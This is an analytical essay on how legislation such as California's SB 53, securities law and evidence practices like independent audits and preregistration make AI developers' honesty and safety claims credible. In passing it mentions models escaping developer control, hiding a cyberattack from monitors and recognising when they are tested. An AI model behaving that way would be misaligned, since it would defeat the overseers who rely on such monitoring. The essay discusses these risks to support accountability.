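Consumer protection laws apply to any product, while California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train AI models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It forbids them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. A risk is catastrophic under the law if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helped someone make a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control.

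The ban would therefore not cover a false claim about how often a model hallucinates in legal research, but it would probably cover a false assurance that monitors would catch a model hiding a major cyberattack.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and must not mislead the public about whether they follow it. Only these developers face fines, of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect the fines.

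SB 53 exempts a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that believed its claim after running only one careless test would meet the first condition but could fail the second.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, contains a similar ban and exception. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These sums are small for the companies concerned. OpenAI, for example, has annualised revenue of about $50 billion.

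| Law | Maximum penalty per violation | Time OpenAI takes to bring in that much |
|---|---|---|
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 | 1.6 seconds |
| Texas and Florida consumer protection laws | $10,000 | 6 seconds |
| SB 53, and a first violation of the RAISE Act | $1 million | 10.5 minutes |
| A later violation of the RAISE Act | $3 million | 32 minutes |

The older laws have the lowest maximum fines per violation, but they may lead to larger total fines because one advertisement can produce thousands of violations. A developer issues only a few system cards a year, so even at $1 million for each false statement in them, the total might stay small. For a large company, the bad publicity from a judgment would probably matter more than the fine.

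Regulators also need someone to tell them that a claim is false. SB 53 protects employees who work on assessing or managing the most serious risks if they report a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the act. It also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous way to report such concerns internally. Under New York's act, employees have to rely on the state's general labour law for protection.

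California's whistleblower protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but it does not list outside assessors such as METR. An engineer who told METR about a faulty monitor might have less protection than one who told the attorney general, even if METR could better understand the problem. This gap matters more now that OpenAI has dismissed three researchers who had worked with outside organisations, whatever the real reason. California's lawsuit also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

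SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but it does not require them to use any. Illinois's SB 315 requires an audit. But Gujarat's corrupt audits were also compulsory, so how much the requirement adds to a developer's credibility will depend on who chooses and pays the auditor.

### What investors can recover

Anthropic's listing in November exposed it to much larger claims than these. People who bought shares in the offering can sue under the Securities Act of 1933 if the registration documents contained a materially false or misleading statement. They do not have to prove that the company intended to mislead. If a false statement about a model came to light and the shares fell from the offering price of $83 to $70, buyers in the offering of about $81 billion would lose about $12.7 billion. Anthropic could reduce the damages by showing that the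 price had fallen for other reasons.

Investors would normally sue over later statements, which could include a launch post or a system card, under a broader rule against securities fraud. They would have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The rule also covers private share sales, so OpenAI's investors have some protection before any listing.

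In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that silence alone does not break the securities fraud rule, but a half-truth can. A developer that ran an honesty test and never mentioned it would probably not be liable, but it might be if it announced improvement "on our honesty tests" while concealing the worst result. The rule therefore covers selective reporting only when the omission makes something the company said misleading.

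In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a company's registration documents can still mislead investors if the company omits facts about the opinion's basis that they would expect to know. A developer that wrote "we believe the risk is low" in such a document might be liable if it had not run the tests that investors would assume supported that judgement.

Under securities laws, investors can sue only over statements that would matter to someone deciding whether to buy a developer's shares. A false claim that a flagship model was safe to sell might well qualify. An inflated score on one honesty test probably would not, unless large customers had relied on it. Customers who were misled but own no shares cannot use these laws.

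### Why the law can reward vagueness

Courts usually allow *puffery*, which is praise so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would rely on it as fact. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was, on its own, an opinion that nobody could prove false. The court found that the slogan became misleading when Papa John's used it beside specific comparisons of sauce and dough, but Papa John's still won because Pizza Hut had not shown that the comparisons influenced customers.

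OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6.2 has the heading "A new standard for professional work", which is almost certainly puffery. Anthropic's statement that Fable 5 had been "made safe for general use" is more specific, because it implies that the company took steps to make the model safe and that they worked. A claim that a model has a hallucination rate of 2% is plainly objective, and a regulator can demand the evidence for it.

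The developer that gives buyers the most useful information therefore takes the greatest legal risk. Suppose that vague praise would earn a developer $40 million at no legal risk, and a precise honesty figure would earn it $50 million. Even if the figure is true, there may be a 3% chance that someone else's test gives a different result and leads to a $500 million lawsuit. That risk has an expected cost of $15 million, which leaves $35 million, so an honest developer will choose vague praise. A dishonest developer, which faces a 20% chance of the same lawsuit, will make the same choice. Buyers then cannot tell from the claims which developer is honest.

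A good-faith exception can change this. If it cuts the honest developer's chance of an expensive lawsuit to 1%, publishing the precise figure earns that developer $45 million after legal costs and becomes the better choice. The dishonest developer still prefers the slogan, as long as the exception doesn't protect it too. Buyers can then treat a precise figure as a good sign and vague praise as a bad one. The exception has to be narrow enough to exclude developers with careless tests, but reliable enough that honest ones trust it.

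The rules on safety frameworks similarly give developers a reason to be vague. SB 53 allows California to fine a large developer that breaks its own framework, but the developer writes the framework. A developer that set a limit such as xAI's 50% lying rate on MASK would clearly breach it at 51%, while a promise to "carefully consider honesty before release" would be very hard to break. Pieces has to define its metrics only when it advertises with them, so it could avoid that duty by calling its product "trusted" instead of citing a hallucination rate.

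Vagueness does not always protect a company. In May 2026 California sued the genetic testing company formerly known as 23andMe, partly for describing its security as meeting the highest industry standards. According to the California Attorney General's *Consumer Protection* (2026), the company's practices fell below industry standards, and the state sued under its False Advertising Law, among others. The company could argue that the phrase was puffery, but a court can compare its practices with existing industry standards. AI developers have no agreed standard for honesty, so a court would have much less basis for testing a phrase like "industry-leading honesty".

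## Which features make a developer's claim credible

A court can punish a false claim only if somebody can show that it is false. In the drug, tobacco, car and AI cases, eight features made exaggeration easier to expose or less tempting. In rough order of how much each one raises a claim's likelihood ratio, they are:

1. an assessor that the developer neither picks nor pays and cannot silence
2. tests that the developer has not tuned the model to and that the model cannot recognise
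3. a method fixed in advance, with every result reported
4. data or access that lets others repeat the test
5. insiders who are free to contradict the claim
6. a real cost to the developer if the claim is false
7. a record of earlier claims that held up
8. a precise measure that could come out badly

The order of the eight features is a judgement, because nobody has compared them all in one setting. A precise measure comes last because a dishonest developer can publish an exact figure as easily as an honest one. But most of the other features depend on it, since nobody can test a claim that has no definite meaning, repeat the test, or punish the developer for a false claim.

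### A measure that could come out badly

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) define *verifiable claims* as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments. They point out that airline passengers trust the technology, laws and institutions that keep flying safe, rather than an aircraft maker's publicity about safety. The group, which included several OpenAI employees, proposed ten ways to build similar support for claims about AI, including outside audits, rewards for people who find safety flaws, and public funding for academics' computing.

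A developer can make a claim look precise by adding decimal places, as Pieces did when it advertised an error rate below 0.001% without saying what it had counted. Even a properly defined figure may measure the wrong thing, as the tar figures for "light" cigarettes did.

Reporting standards are meant to close such gaps, but they are new. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments from the US standards agency in early 2026, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) offers a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It asks developers to report the number of questions, the exact model version, the grading method and what results would prove their conclusion wrong. The checklist covers only reporting, so a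 developer could satisfy every item with a poor test.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the reports stated concretely what would have overturned its conclusions. All three came out before the checklist, so they do not show whether developers follow it now.

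Reed and colleagues also found that a test's format could hide a difference between two models. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that asked for one right answer from a list. When SecureBio, which created the test, later asked the models to find every right answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards, so OpenAI's choice of format is no sign of manipulation. But a reader of OpenAI's report would have wrongly concluded that o3 knew no more about handling viruses than o1.

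### An assessor outside the developer's control

The pollution audits in Gujarat provide the best estimate of how much independence improves an audit's credibility. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, when 59% did. If every violation they reported was real, they passed all of the clean plants but also 88% of the plants that broke the limit. A favourable report therefore had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1, meaning that a clean plant was barely more likely to receive one than a plant that broke the limit. The reforms made false passes about 80% rarer, which would cut the 88% to 18% and raise the ratio to 5.7. The reforms also included back-checks, so not all of this improvement can be attributed to independence.

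A developer can easily create the appearance of independent assessment by inviting a respected assessor, showing it very little and advertising its name. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of audit. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks testing a system through an external interface, with limited internal information. At the next level, they spend months, interview staff in several departments and read unredacted safety documents. A developer could advertise either as "independently audited".

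Brundage and colleagues add that auditors need someone to hold them to account and someone to pay them. They suggest a "regulatory market", in which a government sets the safety results it wants and private bodies compete to design and carry out the oversight. Letting developers choose among those bodies would recreate the problem Europe had with car makers and their testing companies, so a government would have to assign them to developers.

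An assessor's report, however good, covers only what the assessor saw, and it helps only if it reaches the people who rely on the claim. The FDA judged the antidepressant trials strictly, but doctors kept relying on journals, which presented the results more favorably.

### Tests the model cannot prepare for

Volkswagen's cars would have passed the official emissions test even if an independent laboratory had run it. A West Virginia University team found their excess emissions by testing them on ordinary roads. The equivalent for AI models is a test of new questions that look like ordinary work.

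A developer can call a test "private" or "held out" and still have trained its model on very similar questions. OpenAI's note about which tests it had built after training GPT-6 Astra helped address this concern, although outsiders had to take the dates on trust. A model can't have learned the answers to new questions in advance, but it may still realise that it is being tested. Even a realistic test covers only some kinds of task.

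### Plans written before the results

The antidepressant trials also allow a rough estimate of the effect of registration. For the 12 older drugs, journals presented 37 of the 38 successful trials as positive, but also 11 of the 36 that the FDA had judged negative or questionable. A positive article therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 3.2. For the four newer drugs, approved after registration had become normal, journals presented all 15 successful trials as positive and 2 of the 15 others, a ratio of 7.5. The ratio slightly more than doubled, compared with a fivefold rise in Gujarat. Neither figure is exact, and lawsuits may have contributed to the change in medicine, but this difference is the reason for ranking registration below an independent assessor.

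Some researchers now preregister tests of language models. Before running the final test for *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what models say about themselves, the researchers wrote down thirteen expected outcomes with numerical limits, and what they would say if each expectation failed. They ran the test once, and nine outcomes came out exactly as specified. Reporting the other four makes the nine more believable, since a team choosing its results would have left them out.

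*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro using prompts, pass marks and grading scripts locked in a system that records every later change. This would expose anyone who moved a pass mark after seeing the scores, but not someone who had privately run the whole test before locking the files, which is the easiest way for an AI developer to fake a preregistration.

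*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to stop researchers who label data with a language model from changing the prompt until they get the result they want. The researcher registers the prompts, the settings and a rule for which future models qualify, and must then run the study on the first qualifying model that comes out. Because that model does not exist when she registers, she cannot try out prompts on it beforehand.

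The researchers tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model had to identify which peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. The reviews were older than public chatbots, so the researchers assumed none were, and counted a setup as producing a false result if it labelled 3% or more that way. In the other, a model compared people's food diaries for two consecutive days, and a fair setup would have found the second day lower in calories about half the time.

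Thomas and colleagues registered their own plan on 25 March 2026, and the first model to qualify was Grok 4.20. Seven setups had produced false results on the previous model, but six of them did not on Grok. With only seven setups, the true share that fail could be anywhere from 42% to almost 100%, assuming the setups were independent. Across all 20 models in the study, about 73% of the setups that worked on one model failed on the next.

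An outside tester could register an honesty test in this way before a developer releases its next model. The protocol gives less assurance when developers test their own models, because they have a model long before the public does and can try the test on it privately. A developer would have to register the test before training the model, and outsiders would need some way to confirm that it had done so.

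*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, offers a more flexible protocol. Evaluators register their goals and plan, and may change the plan later if they record and justify each change. The paper compares developers' incentives with those of drug makers, and notes that recent system cards from large developers give very little information about whether the company ran other tests and left them out. Registration can reveal such omissions only if someone compares the plan with the report. It also doesn't ensure that the test is a good one, since a developer can register an easy test.

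### Letting others repeat the test

Study 329 stood for 14 years until other researchers reanalysed its original data. For most AI results, outsiders lack the information they would need to attempt a similar check. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, such as the limit on answer length. In 180 cases where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and test, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers supplied none. Some of the missing settings may appear in documents that the collection does not cover, but that helps readers little if they have to search for them.

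Independent repetition is also rare. Of the pairings of a model with a test, 98.2% had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. The organisations may have used different settings, so the differences do not show that anyone exaggerated, but they do show that a single score is not very reliable. Reuel and colleagues also found that none of the 635 benchmarks had a link to a preregistered plan, though this is weaker evidence than it seems because the field for the link is part of their own new format.

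A developer can appear open by publishing its questions and code while leaving out the model version or the prompts it tried first. A repeatable result can also give false reassurance, as with the tar figures. Thomas and colleagues point out that when a researcher chooses a prompt because it produced a particular result, anyone who reruns it on the same model may get that result too.

### Insiders and penalties

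Employees know about unpublished results that outsiders can seldom discover. Tobacco executives' private views became public only when courts forced the companies to release their files. Brundage and colleagues wrote in 2020 that claims about responsible development depend on employees having safe channels for their concerns. A developer can appear to offer such a channel by setting up a hotline that goes to the managers whose decisions the employee wants to report. It can also undermine a good policy in practice. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) gave Meta reasonable marks for its whistleblowing policy but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

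If no employee contradicts a developer's claim, the staff may all agree with it, but they may also be afraid to object or not know whether it is true. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, whatever the reason for it, has made their former colleagues' silence harder to interpret. Staff also cannot correct an error that the company's tests have missed.

Penalties rank slightly lower because they work only if somebody detects the falsehood, and the people who can are often insiders. Volkswagen lost about $20 billion in the United States, but the prospect of penalties had not deterred it, presumably because it did not expect to be caught. A developer can also imitate a costly commitment by promising compensation for "proven deception" and defining the term so narrowly that no customer qualifies.

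### Track records

The same index reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain danger limits. Some had made the pledge depend on what competitors did. The seven experts on the index's panel called this "moving goalposts".

This is good evidence about how far to trust these companies' promises of future restraint, including promises to give assessors more access. It is much weaker evidence about how far to trust their test scores, because a company can make a promise sincerely and openly abandon it when a rival catches up, whereas a false score is already false when it is published.

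Counting broken pledges is also unfair to companies that made pledges, and if buyers punished only broken ones, developers would learn not to make any. The four companies received the four highest grades in the index, from C+ for Anthropic to D+ for Meta. DeepSeek, which got an F, had published no safety framework, so it had no framework pledges to break.

The index has its own leanings. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several panel members share its worries. Four of the nine companies did not answer the survey for the index. These points matter more for the grades, which depend on the panel's opinion, than for the findings about pledges, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new versions of a policy.

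*Artificial Guarantees*, a collection by the campaign group ControlAI, is weaker evidence. One entry contrasts a statement that Anthropic would not work to advance the state of the art with the company's boast that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "raises the industry bar for intelligence". ControlAI, a critic of the companies, included only apparent inconsistencies and left out promises they kept, so the collection doesn't show how often they keep their word.

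The most useful record would list a developer's earlier honesty figures beside the results from outsiders who repeated the same tests. A developer could still build a good record on modest claims and then exploit it to gain trust for a bold one. But ten earlier figures that outsiders had confirmed would be better evidence than any number of kept promises about prices or release dates.

### Which features need each other

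Some features help much more in combination. In the earlier worked example, a buyer who was 60% confident that a model was honest became 62% confident when its developer advertised it as honest, or 68% if the developer never hid a bad result. The table adds a developer with better tests and keeps the other invented probabilities the same. It shows the claim's likelihood ratio, with the buyer's resulting confidence in brackets.

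| | Developer can hide bad results | Bad results always come out |
|---|---|---|
| Tests catch 30% of dishonest models | 1.1 (62%) | 1.4 (68%) |
| Tests catch 80% of dishonest models | 1.3 (66%) | 5.0 (88%) |

Better tests alone raise her confidence by four percentage points and full disclosure alone by six, but the two together raise it by 26. Tests that the model cannot recognise therefore add little if the developer can bury the results, as do strict reporting rules if the tests are poor. An independent assessor ranks first because it can provide both, if it uses its own tests and is free to publish.

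Registration, insiders who are free to speak, and penalties can partly replace one another, because each makes a bad result harder or more expensive to hide. If the tests catch 80% of dishonest models and each feature halves the developer's chance of successfully hiding a problem, the first feature raises the buyer's confidence from 66% to 75%, the second to 81% and the third to 85%.

Open access can replace an appointed assessor for a model on public sale, since anyone can test it, but not for models used only inside the company or for records of past incidents. A good reputation and a legal penalty are also partly interchangeable, so a new company with no reputation to lose can accept a larger penalty instead.

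### Three claims compared

Readers can use these features to judge a slogan that calls a model "truth-seeking", the hallucination rate that Pieces advertised, and Anthropic's 2026 report that Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned hidden code changes 96.2% of the time when it summarised records of them.

| Feature | "Truth-seeking" | Pieces: fewer than 1 in 100,000 | Anthropic: 96.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent assessor | No | Not when it made the claim | No |
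| Tests the model cannot prepare for | No test | Unknown | Unknown |
| Method fixed in advance, all results reported | No | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| Others can repeat the test | No | Partly: hospitals can check their own summaries | No: the records come from Anthropic's training |
| Insiders free to contradict it | Nothing definite to contradict | Unknown | Partly: the law protects reports of the gravest risks |
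| Cost if false | Almost none | Small: no fine | Some: regulators and investors could sue |
| Record of earlier claims | Cannot be checked | Disputed by Texas | Mixed: published bad results, weakened a pledge |
| Precise measure | No | Partly: unclear what it counted | Yes |

A reader might reasonably give the slogan a likelihood ratio of 1.1, the Pieces figure 1.2 and Anthropic's figure 1.5. Someone who began 60% confident in each claim would end up 62%, 64% and 69% confident, respectively. Anthropic's figure gets the highest ratio because its meaning is clear and it shows some failures, but it lacks the features that matter most.

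Anthropic could make its claim more credible with little work. An outside assessor could choose 300 of the records at random and score the summaries again, which would take about 50 hours at ten minutes each. If the true rate were only 90%, the chance of a sample that size showing 96% or more would be less than one in a thousand. This would test the scoring, but not whether the model is equally frank with customers.

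### Objections to demanding so much

Developers can reasonably object to publishing every test question, since they or their rivals could then train models on the answers. But a tester can keep the questions secret and still publish how many there are, how it scores the answers, and every result. MASK withholds a third of its examples to guard against such training. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST has begun a programme that tests models on data they cannot have seen, starting with models that handle both images and text. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single sample question, which gives readers an idea of the test and leaves the rest usable. Outsiders cannot repeat a secret test, but a second assessor can do a back-check, and the tester can publish the questions once it has replaced them.

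Openness could also reveal trade secrets or help people build weapons. Brundage and colleagues accept that these concerns are justified, but warn that companies can use them to evade scrutiny. They propose giving outside auditors secure access to the private material. STREAM similarly lets a developer omit sensitive details if an independent body has seen them and confirms this in the report. The reader then has to trust that body, so it matters who chose it. Many useful facts are not sensitive, such as the denominator of a developer's hallucination rate or the number of honesty tests it ran.

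The concern that strict rules favour large companies is harder to answer. An outside assessment that costs $800,000 is trivial for OpenAI, but it would take 40% of the income of a company that makes $2 million a year. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by exempting smaller companies from the most expensive duties, as California does with its $500 million revenue threshold. Any company can afford the cheaper features. Writing down a plan and reporting every result takes only days, and Carro and colleagues designed their protocol particularly for small and medium-sized teams.

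Weak rules can also favour large companies. If nobody can check a claim, buyers fall back on famous names, and a small developer with an unusually honest model has no way to prove it. Small developers can sometimes allow more outside testing than their larger rivals. Mistral, which came last in the July index, told Axios that the method penalised companies that release their models' *weights*, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. This complaint does not address the criticism of Mistral's safety practices, but releasing weights does make outside testing easier. Anyone who has a model's weights can test it on their own computers for as long as they like without the developer's permission, and the developer cannot withdraw that copy.
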